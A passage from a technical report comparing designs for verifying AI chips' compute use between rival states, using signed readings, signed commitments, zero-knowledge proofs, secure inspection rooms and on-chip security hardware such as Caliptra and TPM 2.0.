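Frigo and shelat also remove the inverse. Multiplying both sides of u₁G + u₂Q = R by s gives eG + rQ = sR, so the circuit only has to confirm that eG + rQ − sR is the curve's zero point. In the small example, 5G + 3Q − 13R = (5 + 9 − 52)G = −38G, which is the zero point because 38 is a multiple of 19. The operator supplies the y-coordinate of R, and the circuit checks that Q and R are on the curve. The new check rejects a few valid signatures, but they prove that it never accepts an invalid one.

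The new equation has three scalar multiplications, and a single loop does all of them. In each round, the circuit takes one bit from each of e, r and s and uses the three bits to select one of eight prepared sums of G, Q and −R. It then doubles the running total and adds the selected sum. Because the operator supplies the running total after every round, the circuit can check all the rounds in parallel.

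Many proof systems make the prover commit to every intermediate value in the circuit. Frigo and shelat avoid this with sumcheck, an older method in which the prover answers random challenges about one layer of the circuit at a time, from the output back to the inputs. A hash function can generate the challenges, so the proof remains a single message. Unmasked answers would leak information, so the prover hides each one with a random number that it committed to at the start. It then uses another proof system, Ligero, to show that the hidden answers would pass sumcheck's checks. Ligero only has to handle the circuit's inputs and the short record of answers, so for ECDSA the prover commits to roughly 50 times fewer values.

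Neither sumcheck nor Ligero needs a trusted setup, which is a ceremony that generates shared parameters from secret random numbers. Frigo and shelat considered such a ceremony impractical for dozens of identity issuers. It would be at least as awkward for rival states, since anyone who kept the secret numbers could prove false totals.

The hash has a separate proof in a field of 2^128 elements, where addition is the same as exclusive-or. This makes proofs about SHA-256 almost ten times faster, but an operator could exploit the split by using the hash of the true reading, 1,240, in the signature proof and the hash of a false reading, 1,210, in the other. To prevent this, both proofs also compute a checksum ax + b of the hash x, and the two results must match. The verifier chooses its share of the secret numbers a and b at random, after the operator has committed to the hash and to its own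 share, so the operator cannot pick a and b to give two different hashes the same checksum.

### Measured times

Frigo and shelat (2024) proved knowledge of one ECDSA signature in 59 milliseconds, two in 87 and three in 110, on a single core of a Xeon server. In *libZK*, Frigo, shelat and colleagues (2026) report 16.7, 26.5 and 38.3 milliseconds for the same three proofs on a Mac with an M4 processor, and 10.3, 16.0 and 23.4 milliseconds to verify them. The newer processor accounts for part of the speedup, and they estimate that better algorithms gained more than 20%. The earlier circom-ecdsa circuit, which emulates the field arithmetic, takes 140 seconds on one core.

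These benchmarks treat the hash as public, so a proof about readings would take longer. SHA-256 processes a message of up to 55 bytes in one block, which is enough for an identifier, a sequence number and a count. Frigo and shelat report 5.3 milliseconds for a proof about one block. A proof for a single reading would take about 22 milliseconds plus the time for the checksums, and each extra signature would add about 11 milliseconds plus the time for its hash.

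Identity documents take far longer. In the 2024 tests, a proof of age from a standard digital driving licence took about 1.2 seconds. It covered two signatures and a file of up to 2,231 bytes, and Frigo and shelat found that hashing the file was the slowest part. eid-privacy's *Crescent Longfellow showdown* (2025) instead names parsing, or locating the right entry in a file whose layout varies. A chip's reading would be short and have a fixed layout, so it would avoid most of the work of both hashing and parsing. The closest case Frigo and shelat tested was an invented 183-byte credential with a fixed layout. Its proof covered two signatures and took 332 milliseconds on the server, without the faster field for hashing.

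The choice of signature matters more if the chips have to stay secure against a large quantum computer, which could break ECDSA. Frigo and colleagues report 858 milliseconds for a signature made with ML-DSA-44, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. That is about 50 times as long as for ECDSA.

### Use since 2024

The system, now called Longfellow, has moved from research into products. Slides presented at the IETF, which develops internet standards, list Google Wallet as a deployment and the dating app Bumble as a service that accepts its proofs. *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner* (Stapelberg, 2025) describes plans for age checks by Germany's savings banks, which have more than 50 million customers. The European Commission's age-verification project has chosen Longfellow as an experimental feature. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group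 has written a second, compatible implementation.

A written standard is further off. *Longfellow ZK* (Frigo and shelat, 2026) defines the protocol in an Internet-Draft, which has no official standing yet. *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation* (Shelat, 2026) announced in September 2026 that Google was giving the code to the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance so that no single vendor would control it.

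This record is good evidence that a phone can prove that it holds an ordinary hardware signature quickly enough for daily use. It is weaker evidence for compute accounting, because an age check involves one or two signatures and doesn't add anything up.

### Errors in the circuit and the number of signatures

The verifier accepts any proof whose secret inputs satisfy the circuit, so one missing constraint can let an operator prove a false total. Constraints have been missing from real circuits that use emulated arithmetic of the kind in the modulo-23 example. According to a bug list on Ecosyste.ms, circom-ecdsa checked the length of the quotient but not the remainder, so a prover could supply a wrong remainder. Least Authority's *Security Audit Report* on Linea, a blockchain system, also lists missing or incomplete constraints in circuits that handle ECDSA.

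Longfellow avoids the emulation, but Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a security review, lists 13 issues with it. In one, of undetermined severity, the ECDSA circuit allowed intermediate points that are not on the curve. In another, rated high severity, the software did not check which circuit it had loaded. Google's *Reviews* states that the latest release addresses all 13, but Google leaves the circuit check to whoever runs the verifier. They should do it once at start-up because it is too slow to repeat for every proof.

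An operator could exploit a gap in the circuit without anyone noticing, because the false proof would look like any other and the verifier would have no readings to compare with the total. In the signed-commitment design, the verifier checks signatures with ordinary software, so only the range proof could contain such a gap.

Proving work also grows with the number of signatures, and the published ECDSA benchmarks cover at most three. Frigo and shelat suggest that their combination of sumcheck and Ligero is hard to outperform for problems with between 1,000 and 20 million secret values. One signature check has about 1,000 inputs, so checking the example fleet's 20,000 readings would take about 20 million inputs, the top of that range, without counting any hashing.

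## Designs that avoid the choice

Some designers have tried to avoid choosing between a chip that makes commitments and a circuit that checks signatures. The earliest attempt described here replaced the signature on the reading with something a proof system handles more easily.

### A tag in place of a signature

Backes and colleagues designed ADSNARK so that the circuit contains no signature check at all. The device attaches to each reading x a tag

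μ = φ + κx,

which it calculates modulo the same large prime as the proof system. The number κ is a secret that the device picks once and uses for every reading. The number φ changes each time. The device computes it from the reading's label, using a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The operator receives x and μ, but neither κ nor φ.

Suppose the prime is 101, κ = 20, and a chip's readings are 3 and 5, with labels that give φ values of 17 and 60. The tags are 17 + 20 · 3 = 77 and 60 + 20 · 5 = 160 ≡ 59. The operator adds the readings to get 8 and the tags to get 77 + 59 = 136 ≡ 35. A verifier that knows κ and can compute φ from the labels gets (17 + 60) + 20 · 8 = 237 ≡ 35, which matches the operator's tag total. An operator that claimed a total of 7 would have to lower its tag total by κ, which it doesn't know. Subtraction and other public weights work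 the same way.

Each φ masks the κx added to it, so the tags reveal nothing useful about κ as long as no label repeats. Suppose the chip malfunctions and also tags a reading of 4 under the first label. The new tag is 17 + 20 · 4 = 97, and the operator can find κ by subtracting the old tag, since 97 − 77 = 20. It can then recover φ from any tag it holds and make a valid tag for any number under that tag's label. A repeated label is therefore more damaging here than in the signed-reading design, where it only lets the operator choose between two genuine readings.

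### Why the check can stay outside the circuit

Adding tags proves a sum, but Backes and colleagues wanted to support any circuit. They built on Pinocchio, a SNARK from 2013 in which the verifier already computes a weighted sum. Its verification key contains a fixed curve point for each public input, A₁, A₂ and so on. The verifier multiplies each point by the matching input and adds the results, which ties the proof to those inputs. When the inputs are secret readings, the verifier can't do this, so ADSNARK divides the work differently:

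1. The operator computes the sum itself, X = x₁A₁ + x₂A₂ + … + x_kA_k, and sends it to the verifier.
2. The operator combines the tags with the same points, M = μ₁A₁ + μ₂A₂ + … + μ_kA_k, and sends that too.
3. The verifier combines the φ values in the same way to get F, and checks that M = F + κX.
4. The verifier uses X in Pinocchio's usual checks, as if it had computed X itself.

Step 3 works because every genuine tag equals φ + κx, so the same relation holds when each tag multiplies a curve point. To put a false reading into X, the operator would have to adjust M by a multiple of κ. The authenticity check is therefore a single equation, and the circuit contains only the claim about the readings.

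If the verifier saw X itself, it could test guesses about the readings. To hide X, the operator adds a random multiple of a fixed point to it. The operator also adds the same multiple of a second point, which is κ times the first, to M, so the two sides of the check still match. The setup supplies the second point without revealing κ.

In the form above, the verifier needs the device's secret key. An electricity supplier that installs its own meters could hold that key. The readings stay hidden even from a verifier that has it. But anyone with the key can make valid tags as well as check them. If one state used these tags as evidence that another had cheated, a third state could not tell whether the accuser had forged them.

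ADSNARK also has a public mode, in which the device multiplies a fixed curve point by φ and puts an ordinary signature on the result and the label. The verifier checks these signatures openly, then tests the equation from step 3 using pairings, functions that can compare products of numbers hidden inside curve points. Each signature covers φ and the label but not the reading, so the verifier can see the signature without learning the count.

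### The billing experiment

Backes and colleagues tested ADSNARK on an electricity bill with 48 readings a day and a price that changes at five thresholds. They compared it with their generic construction, which puts every signature check in the circuit. For 28 days, or 1,344 readings, the results were:

| | Signatures in the circuit | Tags, secret key | Tags, public mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 629 s | 18.4 s | 18.4 s |
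| Time to verify | 0.08 s | 0.04 s | 0.82 s |
| Size of proof | 0.3 KB | 0.4 KB | 168 KB |
| Size of proving key | 497 MB | 71 MB | 71 MB |

The proof is much larger in public mode because the verifier needs 128 bytes for each reading, 64 for the signature and 64 for the curve point.

The 629-second figure is again based on only 1,000 constraints per signature. Backes and colleagues put SHA-1, an older hash function, at roughly 24,000 on its own, so a real circuit would have been much slower at the time. But signature circuits have improved since then. If each extra ECDSA signature still took Longfellow about 11 milliseconds at this scale, 1,344 signatures would take around 15 seconds plus hashing, though on a much faster processor. The 34-fold gap is therefore a poor guide to the difference today.

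### Ten thousand keys

The household in this experiment has one meter, but the example fleet has 10,000 chips, each of which would have its own κ. Backes and colleagues describe an extension for several devices, in which the operator computes a separate X and M for each key. The proof then contains three curve points per device, and the verifier repeats step 3 for each device. They expected few devices, as in their example of a car with a GPS unit and a driving sensor. The example fleet would need 30,000 curve points, plus about 2.6 megabytes of signatures and φ points for its 20,000 readings. A verifier could handle that much data, but the experiments cover at most 1,344 readings from one device.

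Giving every chip the same κ would shrink the proof, but an operator that extracted κ from one chip could then forge readings for all of them.

The trusted setup causes more trouble, because the parties have to repeat it for every new circuit and it includes a point for each device's κ. If a treaty changed its rule or the operator bought more chips, the parties would have to extend or repeat the setup. The tag also ties the chip to proof systems that use the same prime. A chip maker that adopts the tag gives up much of the flexibility that makes ordinary signatures attractive.

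Later research uses the same idea with different components. In *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs on Signed Data with Applications to Verifiable Computation*, Fiore and Tucker (2022) consider a server that receives a stream of data from a trusted provider and proves results about it to others. They combine a SNARK with a linearly homomorphic signature, which lets anyone turn signatures on several values into a signature on a weighted sum of them. Anthoine, Cozzo and Fiore say that signature was slow to verify, and they propose a replacement in *Verification-efficient Homomorphic Signatures for Verifiable Computation over Data Streams*. A stream from one provider is more like the output of one chip than the output of a fleet.

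### Signed photographs

News photographs raise a similar problem. Leica, Sony and Nikon have developed cameras that sign their pictures under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Newspapers usually crop, shrink or blur a picture before publishing it, so the camera's signature no longer matches. *VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, lets the editor prove that a published picture comes from a signed original through permitted edits, without showing the original. The editor corresponds to the operator, the camera to the chip, and the reader's web browser to the verifier.

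Hashing takes most of the proving time. A 30-megapixel photograph is about 90 megabytes, and the circuit has to process all of it to confirm the hash the camera signed. Even with Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, a machine with 131 gigabytes of memory could not complete the proof for one megapixel. Datta and colleagues therefore offer two modes, depending on how much work the signer can do.

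The mode for a weak signer, such as a camera, uses a hash made almost entirely of additions and multiplications by public constants. The camera treats the pixel values as a long list and multiplies it by a public random matrix with 128 rows, modulo a prime. It then hashes the resulting 128 numbers to 32 bytes with Poseidon and signs those bytes with an ordinary scheme such as ECDSA. Instead of proving all 128 rows separately, the editor combines them into one, using random weights fixed after it has committed to the picture, and proves the product for that row. If any of the 128 results were wrong, the combined result would almost certainly be wrong too.

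This hash is secure only if the numbers in the list are small. Without a limit, anyone could find two lists with the same hash by solving linear equations. So the editor must also prove that every pixel value lies between 0 and 255. It merges the pixel values with the list 0, 1, 2, …, 255, sorts the combined list, and proves that each entry either equals the one before it or exceeds it by 1. If the limit were 3, the pixel values 2, 0 and 2 would give 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, which passes. A pixel value of 5 would fail because it would leave a jump from 3 to 5.

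The other mode is for a signer with ample computing power, such as a company that signs the images its AI model generates. The signer finds a polynomial whose values at a fixed series of points are the pixel values, makes a short commitment to it, and signs the commitment. The editor uses PLONK, a proof system that stores a circuit's values in a polynomial and can prove that two positions hold the same value. Datta and colleagues extend this check to link the signed polynomial to the one in the proof. The circuit then contains only the edit, and the reader's browser checks the signature outside the proof.

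The strong-signer mode is thus a version of the signed-commitment design. Unlike a Pedersen commitment to a single reading, a polynomial commitment can hold a whole file and feed it directly into any circuit.

### What the two modes cost

Datta and colleagues report that a proof for a 90-megabyte photograph takes under an hour and costs about $2.42 in rented computing when the signer is weak. With a strong signer, it takes under five minutes and costs about $0.09.

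The higher figure includes extra work by the editor that makes checking faster. A simpler version of the hash proof takes 24 minutes and costs $0.99, but checking it takes the reader's computer more than three minutes instead of 0.2 seconds. The lower figure excludes a setup step that took 2 to 11 minutes, depending on the edit. Blurring a small region took almost six minutes even without this step.

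The strong-signer mode also moves work to the signer. For a 30-megapixel picture, the matrix hash took 4.2 seconds and used 3 megabytes of memory. The faster of two polynomial commitments took 19.8 seconds and used 18.9 gigabytes, far more than a camera has.

*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) reduces the memory needed. It encodes the picture as a polynomial in many variables, none raised to a power above one, which avoids the large Fourier transforms behind much of VerITAS's memory use. With a weak signer, it proved the cropping of a 33-megapixel picture on a laptop in 6.6 minutes, using 27 gigabytes of memory. On the same laptop, VerITAS ran out of memory above 4 megapixels. For a strong signer, HyperVerITAS cut the commitment time to 4.2 seconds and the memory to 10.2 gigabytes.

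In exchange, the proof for the 33-megapixel picture is about 363 megabytes, more than three times the size of the original, and takes 63 seconds to verify. Another version of HyperVerITAS has proofs of about 55 kilobytes but could not handle pictures larger than 8 megapixels on the laptop. VIMz, a rival system that proves an edit in small steps, needs only 9.4 gigabytes and produces an 11-kilobyte proof for the full 33 megapixels, but takes nearly two hours to do so.

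Greiner and colleagues also point out a privacy flaw in VerITAS. To turn a pixel grey, the editor adds 0.30 times its red value, 0.59 times its green value and 0.11 times its blue value, then rounds the sum. VerITAS gives the verifier the rounding errors so that the circuit can work in whole numbers. The verifier may be able to combine these errors with the grey picture to reconstruct the original colours closely. HyperVerITAS keeps the errors secret and proves only that they are small. A metering proof that rounded each chip's use, for example to whole hours, would need the same precaution.

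### From one photograph to many readings

A fleet produces many tiny messages signed with different keys, unlike a photograph, which is one large message with one signature. In VerITAS's weak-signer mode, checking the photograph's single ECDSA signature adds 45 seconds to a proof that otherwise takes up to an hour. For the example fleet, the 20,000 signature checks would be the largest part of the proving work, and VerITAS does not speed them up.

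The matrix hash would not help with such short messages either. Datta and colleagues found that Poseidon was faster to prove than the matrix hash for pictures below about 10,000 pixels. For a single 12-byte count, the matrix hash would produce 4,096 bytes, more than 300 times the length of the count. There is also little reason for each chip to make a polynomial commitment to one number, because a Pedersen commitment is simpler and can be added to others to give a commitment to the total.

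The strong-signer mode becomes useful if a trusted device first merges the readings into one file. The flexHEG log that Petrie and Aarne describe has a 28-byte entry for each accelerator, so a log for 10,000 chips would take 280 kilobytes. That is over 300 times smaller than the photograph, so a much less powerful processor should be able to compute a polynomial commitment to it. The operator could then prove any rule about the log, including one with many comparisons, without a signature check in the circuit. But the verifier would have to trust the merging device as well as the chips, because that device could leave out a chip or change its count.

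### Signed hashes and a secure room

Cankaya proposes inspecting the data instead of proving claims about it. Taps on the network cables sign hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. An optical splitter sends each hash to both sides, so the operator can recompute it and confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to regenerate it.

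Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data to a secure room inside its own data centre. The room has no outside connections except a few monitored links, and it contains at least three computers, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each computer receives the same data, checks it against the hashes, reruns the AI workload that the operator says produced it, and tests the result against the agreed rules. The verdict leaves the room only if the computers' results match, and it contains little more than which hashes passed. An operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the inspection.

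Checking a random sample of the records keeps the work manageable. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching one. This probability does not depend on the total number of records, so a larger data centre needs no more checks to catch the same fraction of false records.

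A sample cannot establish a total, however, because the unchecked records also count toward it, and ordinary hashes cannot be added like Pedersen commitments. But counter readings are small enough for the computers in the room to check them all. If each chip signed a hash of its reading and a random value, the computers could open all 20,000 hashes, add up the fleet's use and report only whether the total was within the limit. This would require neither a special commitment nor a circuit.

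That would differ from Cankaya's system, in which the AI chips sign nothing. With taps alone, the computers would have to estimate use by rerunning the declared work and calculating how busy it would have kept the chips.

### What the room gains and whom it requires each side to trust

The taps and the room work with existing AI chips. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than a tenth of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth, and to be ready in weeks or months. Because the operator keeps the underlying data, the verifier can apply new rules or better software to old records. Confidential data never leaves the data centre, even in encrypted form.

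Neither side has to trust a chip that the other made. The verifier relies on its own computer in the room, and on guards and inspections to ensure that no traffic bypasses the taps. Both sides have to trust the optical splitters and one-way links that control where data goes. These parts contain no digital logic, and the simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

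The room puts the operator's secrets at greater risk than the other designs do. In those designs, no device the verifier controls ever handles a plain reading. In the room, the verifier's computer handles readings, customer data and possibly a model's weights, and the operator depends on physical barriers to keep them inside. Cankaya considers a leak of even a few bits serious. A malicious computer could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate. They would also need a procedure for telling cheating from accidents, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit and make a hash fail to match.

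Nuclear arms control has precedents, such as TRIS, an isolated device that analyses a simplified radiation spectrum from a warhead. But Cankaya notes that after three decades of research, rival states still have no electronics that both sides trust beyond extremely simple chips. The room therefore relies on several computers that check one another. The proposal is a working draft, and the taps still need engineering tests and attempts to break them.

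Cankaya's fallback is to replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. The verifier would keep its signed hashes, and the operator would prove that the data behind a sample of them follows the rules. Proving one pass of a language model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) took 803 seconds on a single A100 GPU. At that rate, 3,000 such samples would take the GPU 28 days. The proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions at every step, and nobody has reproduced that rounding efficiently inside a proof. Proving a total from whole-number counter readings avoids both problems because the operator doesn't have to rerun a model.

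## What each design asks of the chip

Under either design, the trusted part of the chip needs a counter that the operator cannot rewrite, a private key, an engine that signs with that key, and a sequence number that survives a loss of power. Signed commitments need a few more parts. On an elliptic curve, a Pedersen commitment has the form mG + rH, which takes two scalar multiplications and one point addition to compute.

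| Part of the chip | Signed reading | Signed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Protected counter and sequence number | Yes | Yes |
| Private key and signing engine | Yes | Yes |
| Scalar multiplications per reading, with ECDSA | 1 | 3 |
| Secret random numbers per reading, with ECDSA | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed points G and H | No | Yes, the same in every chip |
| Data for the operator alone | Reading | Reading and its random value |

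Randomness matters in both designs. An ECDSA signer picks a secret random number for every signature. If it uses the same number twice, anyone who holds both signatures and both messages can solve two equations for the private key. The operator holds all of these, so it could recover the key and sign any reading it liked. Ed25519, another widely used signature scheme, avoids this danger by deriving the number from the key and the message. A chip that makes commitments has another random value to protect, and one that is easy to guess would expose readings to the verifier.

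The opening must also reach the operator and nobody else. Kursawe and colleagues note that meters with signed commitments need an extra secure channel to the customer for this reason. A plain reading also needs a private route, which narrows the difference between the designs. But the committing chip has to keep two outputs separate, one for the verifier and one for the operator.

The extra parts require computing time, silicon area and auditing effort, and needing little of one doesn't mean needing little of the others. A calculation can be slow on a small processor but need no new circuitry, and one that runs in microseconds can still be hard to certify.

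### Computing time on weak hardware

The most discouraging measurement comes from Eccles and Halak (2017), in *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering*. They compared two ways of billing a household. In their "simple" protocol, the meter stores the prices, works out the bill itself, deletes the readings and signs the total. Their three-party protocol is a variant of Jawurek and colleagues' signed-commitment scheme. They timed the slowest operation in each, averaging 300 runs on each of three machines:

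| Machine | One commitment | One Ed25519 signature |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi B+, 700 MHz | 71 s | 2.2 ms |
| Novena board, 1.2 GHz | 25.8 s | 0.67 ms |
| Desktop with Intel i5 | 1.14 s | 0.05 ms |

On the Raspberry Pi, a commitment took about 32,000 times as long as a signature. Eccles and Halak concluded that the three-party protocol had no advantage for their purposes and might be too slow for the cheap microcontrollers in many meters.

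Most of that gap comes from the choice of arithmetic. The signatures use an elliptic curve, while the commitments use integers modulo a prime of at least 2,048 bits. The commitments' random exponent can also be as long as that prime, although only its remainder modulo the 256-bit number q affects the result. Reducing the exponent first would make it at least eight times shorter.

A commitment on the same curve as the signature should take 4 or 5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, because an Ed25519 signature is mostly one scalar multiplication of a fixed point and a commitment needs two. This estimate is based on the signature timing, and the comparison does not include a measurement of commitments.

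The conclusion in favour of the simple protocol doesn't apply to a fleet of chips either. In that protocol, the meter calculates the total and signs only the result, so it isn't the signed-reading design. A meter can do this because it measures all of a household's use, but no chip in a fleet of 10,000 measures the use of the other 9,999.

Even at 71 seconds per commitment, a Raspberry Pi would keep up with hourly readings, spending 2% of its time on commitments. Eccles and Halak also conclude that the Pi could handle hourly billing with either protocol, and that only billing by the second would rule out commitments.

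Tests on real meters support the lower estimate. Kursawe and colleagues worked with the meter maker Elster to run one of their aggregation protocols on a production meter, where it took under a second per measurement. *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid*, by Defend and Kursawe, describes a later test on 100 Elster meters, each with a 72 MHz processor. Both tests masked the readings and made no commitments, so we can infer little from their running times about the signed-commitment design.

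The time a meter took to create a key pair, about 125 milliseconds, is a more useful figure. Creating a key pair on an elliptic curve is mainly one scalar multiplication, so a commitment on the same meter should take around a quarter of a second. Making one commitment an hour would use 0.007% of the processor's time. Defend and Kursawe also ran a version of Rial and Danezis's billing protocol on a meter. They found that it performed well and that even public-key operations finished almost instantly, but they give no timing for the protocol.

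An AI chip in either metering design also has an easier job than a phone's secure element, because it signs each reading only once. When an issuer ties an anonymous credential, such as a proof of age that hides the owner's name, to one phone, the secure element has to take part every time the owner shows the credential, as Friedrichs, Harding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Device-Bound Anonymous Credentials With(out) Trusted Hardware*.

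### Silicon area and the engines already on chips

A chip that already has a small security processor may need no new circuitry for commitments, only room for more code. For a sense of scale, the masking protocol took 15.6 kilobytes of program memory and 4.8 kilobytes of working memory on the Elster meters, including the code that manages keys. Commitment code might need more or less.

Caliptra is a published design for the root of trust in a data-centre chip, the block that checks the chip's firmware and vouches for its identity. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, in revision 2.1, lists most of the parts in the table at the start of this section:

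- an engine for P-384, a standard 384-bit elliptic curve;
- an engine for ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant signature scheme;
- hardware for SHA-256, SHA-512 and SHA-3;
- a vault for keys;
- an optional built-in random number generator, which chip makers can replace with their own;
- a 32-bit RISC-V processor with 256 KiB of instruction memory.

The specification includes no counter of AI work. A chip maker would have to add one, along with a route for sending its values that the operator's software cannot write to. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) show another part of the host chip sending measurements to Caliptra during start-up, so the idea of such a route is not new.

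Caliptra might be able to compute a Pedersen commitment with new firmware alone, but whether its curve engine can help depends on which intermediate values the firmware can read. In version 2.0, the engine gained support for ECDH, a method for agreeing on a shared key that multiplies a given point by a secret number. A commitment needs two such multiplications and then adds the resulting points. Adding them takes both coordinates of each point, but standard ECDH returns only the x-coordinate.

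The firmware could instead do all the arithmetic on the RISC-V processor, which has a multiplication instruction. Scaling the Elster result by clock speed alone, to the 500 MHz used in one of the specification's examples, gives roughly 36 milliseconds for a commitment on a 256-bit curve. Differences between the processors could make this several times slower, but hourly readings would still not be difficult.

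NVIDIA's GPUs already sign attestation reports, so they too have a key and a signing engine. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each GPU contains 10 to 40 processor cores based on RISC-V, some of which handle management and security. A small program on such a core could produce the commitments. But only NVIDIA could install it, because secure boot, which checks a chip's firmware at start-up, accepts only code that the manufacturer has signed.

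### The commit command in TPM 2.0

A widely deployed standard already includes something close to on-chip commitment. *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) notes that TPM 2.0, the current standard for Trusted Platform Modules, has functions for tying an anonymous credential to a device.

One of these functions is the command TPM2_Commit. The host computer sends the TPM a curve point. The TPM generates a secret random number, multiplies the point by it, and returns the result and a counter value that identifies the random number. The host uses the returned point to build its part of a proof. In a later command, the TPM combines the same random number with its private key to complete a signature.

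So a cheap security chip can multiply points it receives from outside and keep its random numbers secret between commands. But TPM2_Commit commits to a random number for use in a signature and takes no meter reading as input. Software outside the TPM could add the missing term mG, but then the operator would control the reading m. The meter that Jawurek and colleagues describe would need a different command, because its TPM commits to each reading and signs the result.

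### Signing a batch and recomputing the commitments

Smart meters often have very slow connections. Over power lines, according to Defend and Kursawe, the speed can fall to a few bits per second. A 256-byte commitment for every 4-byte reading is a heavy load on such a line. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter makers that Danezis worked on, avoids sending commitments over that line:

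1. The meter and the customer share a 20-byte key. For each half-hour, the meter uses this key and the time to derive an encryption key and the random value for a commitment.
2. The meter encrypts the reading and computes the commitment.
3. At the end of the day or week, the meter signs all the commitments together. It sends the supplier the encrypted readings, their times and the one signature.
4. The customer's phone or computer decrypts the readings, derives the same random values and recomputes the commitments. It sends these to the supplier with the bill.
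5. The supplier checks the meter's signature against the recomputed commitments, then checks the bill.

A day's 48 commitments would take 12,288 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for the encrypted readings and their times. The signature adds 256 bytes per batch, an overhead of 66.7% for daily batches, 9.6% for weekly ones and 2.2% for monthly ones. Microsoft's patent on the method, *Privacy-preserving metering with low overhead*, notes that the meter can discard the commitments once it has signed them. It also names cloud computing as a resource that such a meter could measure.

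This method suits AI chips mainly because one shared key replaces all the separate random values. The chip sends the operator that key once, over a private channel, and afterwards needs no fresh randomness for its commitments. It must never use the same time or sequence number for two different readings, because both commitments would then contain the same random value. Saving bandwidth is a weak reason to use the method in a data centre. On a 256-bit curve, a commitment fits in 33 bytes, so the example fleet's 7.2 million commitments a month take only 238 megabytes.

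With cumulative counters, a verifier needs only two of a chip's 720 monthly commitments to calculate its use, but if the chip signs them as one batch, the verifier needs all 720 to check the signature. A hash tree would solve this. The chip would hash the commitments in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remained, which it would sign. The operator could then show that a commitment belongs to the batch by supplying about ten other hashes.

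### Auditing the trusted part

Kursawe and colleagues call signed commitments a "simple modification" to a meter. The certified core, which has few resources to spare, must add a routine for scalar multiplication, two constants and a way to produce random values. The operator can recompute every commitment from its opening, so it would quickly find errors in the arithmetic. Poor randomness is harder to detect because the output looks normal.

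The operator of an AI chip must also be unable to change the constants, or it could choose a pair that would let it open commitments to false numbers. Microsoft's patent leaves the constants for whoever runs the metering system to configure. On an AI chip, the maker could instead put them in permanent memory and publish how it derived them.

Auditors also have to look for physical leaks. Petrie and Aarne require the flexHEG guarantee processor, the separate security chip in their proposal, to perform its cryptography without revealing secrets through timing or power use. This requirement applies to the private key in both designs and, with commitments, also to the reading and its random value.

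They suggest several ways to win the trust of people who distrust the manufacturer. Engineers could publish the processor's design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They could also buy three processors from different makers, run the same program on all of them and accept the output that most of them produce. This works only if honest processors produce identical outputs. Three processors that each drew their own random values would produce three different commitments to the same reading, so they would have to derive those values from a shared key, as Danezis's meters do.

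A chip that signs plain readings has less hardware to audit, but someone still has to specify and certify the circuit that checks its signatures. Lehmann and Zacharakis write that efforts to standardise circuit-based proof systems have run for more than eight years without agreement. Errors in the circuit are easier to repair than errors in the chip, because the circuit is software that the operator and verifier can replace without modifying 10,000 chips.

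Fitting a new format into existing systems can take more work than people expect. Defend and Kursawe chose the masking protocol for their test on 100 smart meters largely because a masked reading takes 4 bytes, the same as a plain one, so the message format didn't have to change. The billing protocol was also efficient, but it would have required major changes to fit the meters' communication standard. They also spent more time persuading the industry than running the tests, and made their first breakthrough when they explained the protocols with Lego bricks.

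### Fixed logic or an updatable processor

If hardware can't be changed once it is installed, that is a reason to keep its output as simple as possible. Eccles and Halak chose large primes for their commitments because replacing installed meters is expensive and the cryptography has to last. A fixed chip may also lack a function that people later want, as has happened with phones. Lehmann and Zacharakis say the limits of secure elements were a key reason why Europe's digital identity wallet is starting without anonymous credentials and relying on batches of single-use credentials instead.

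The same case also shows that cryptographers can make up for a missing function later. Lehmann and Zacharakis built a proof that connects ordinary phone signatures to anonymous credentials without changing the secure element. The proof takes under half a second and about 1.5 kilobytes. A plain signature leaves room for this kind of repair, but a chip with a flawed commitment routine would be harder to fix unless it could also sign plain readings.

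FlexHEG instead proposes making the security processor updatable, so that a chip could ship with signed readings and switch to commitments once the parties had agreed on a curve and its fixed points. Petrie and Aarne estimate that putting new hardware into the accelerators used for leading AI development would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time for older chips to become obsolete. A firmware change could arrive much sooner. Caliptra can load new firmware by resetting only its processor, while its other circuits keep running and its memory stays intact.

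An updatable chip would also cope better with quantum computers. ML-DSA would keep signatures secure, but a large quantum computer could break the binding of a Pedersen commitment, and signing the commitment with ML-DSA would not restore it. Hash commitments would remain binding, but they cannot be added together. A chip with fixed Pedersen logic would then no longer be useful, whereas an updatable chip could switch to signing plain readings with ML-DSA.

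But updates create a new way to cheat. New firmware could make a counter run slow, which would help the operator, or leak readings, which would help the verifier. Defend and Kursawe note that an electricity company could spy on a customer by using a firmware update to switch off the meter's privacy features. The meter could guard against this by alerting the customer to every change and showing a hash of the new code, but they doubt that manufacturers would build this in.

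Petrie and Aarne would have the processor accept an update only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance had approved it. With two rival states, both would probably have to approve, so each could block a patch that the other urgently needed. Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change the rules for approving later ones, so the two states would have to examine such updates most carefully. Approval rules don't stop physical attacks. An attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage at the right moment during start-up can make some devices accept firmware that nobody approved.

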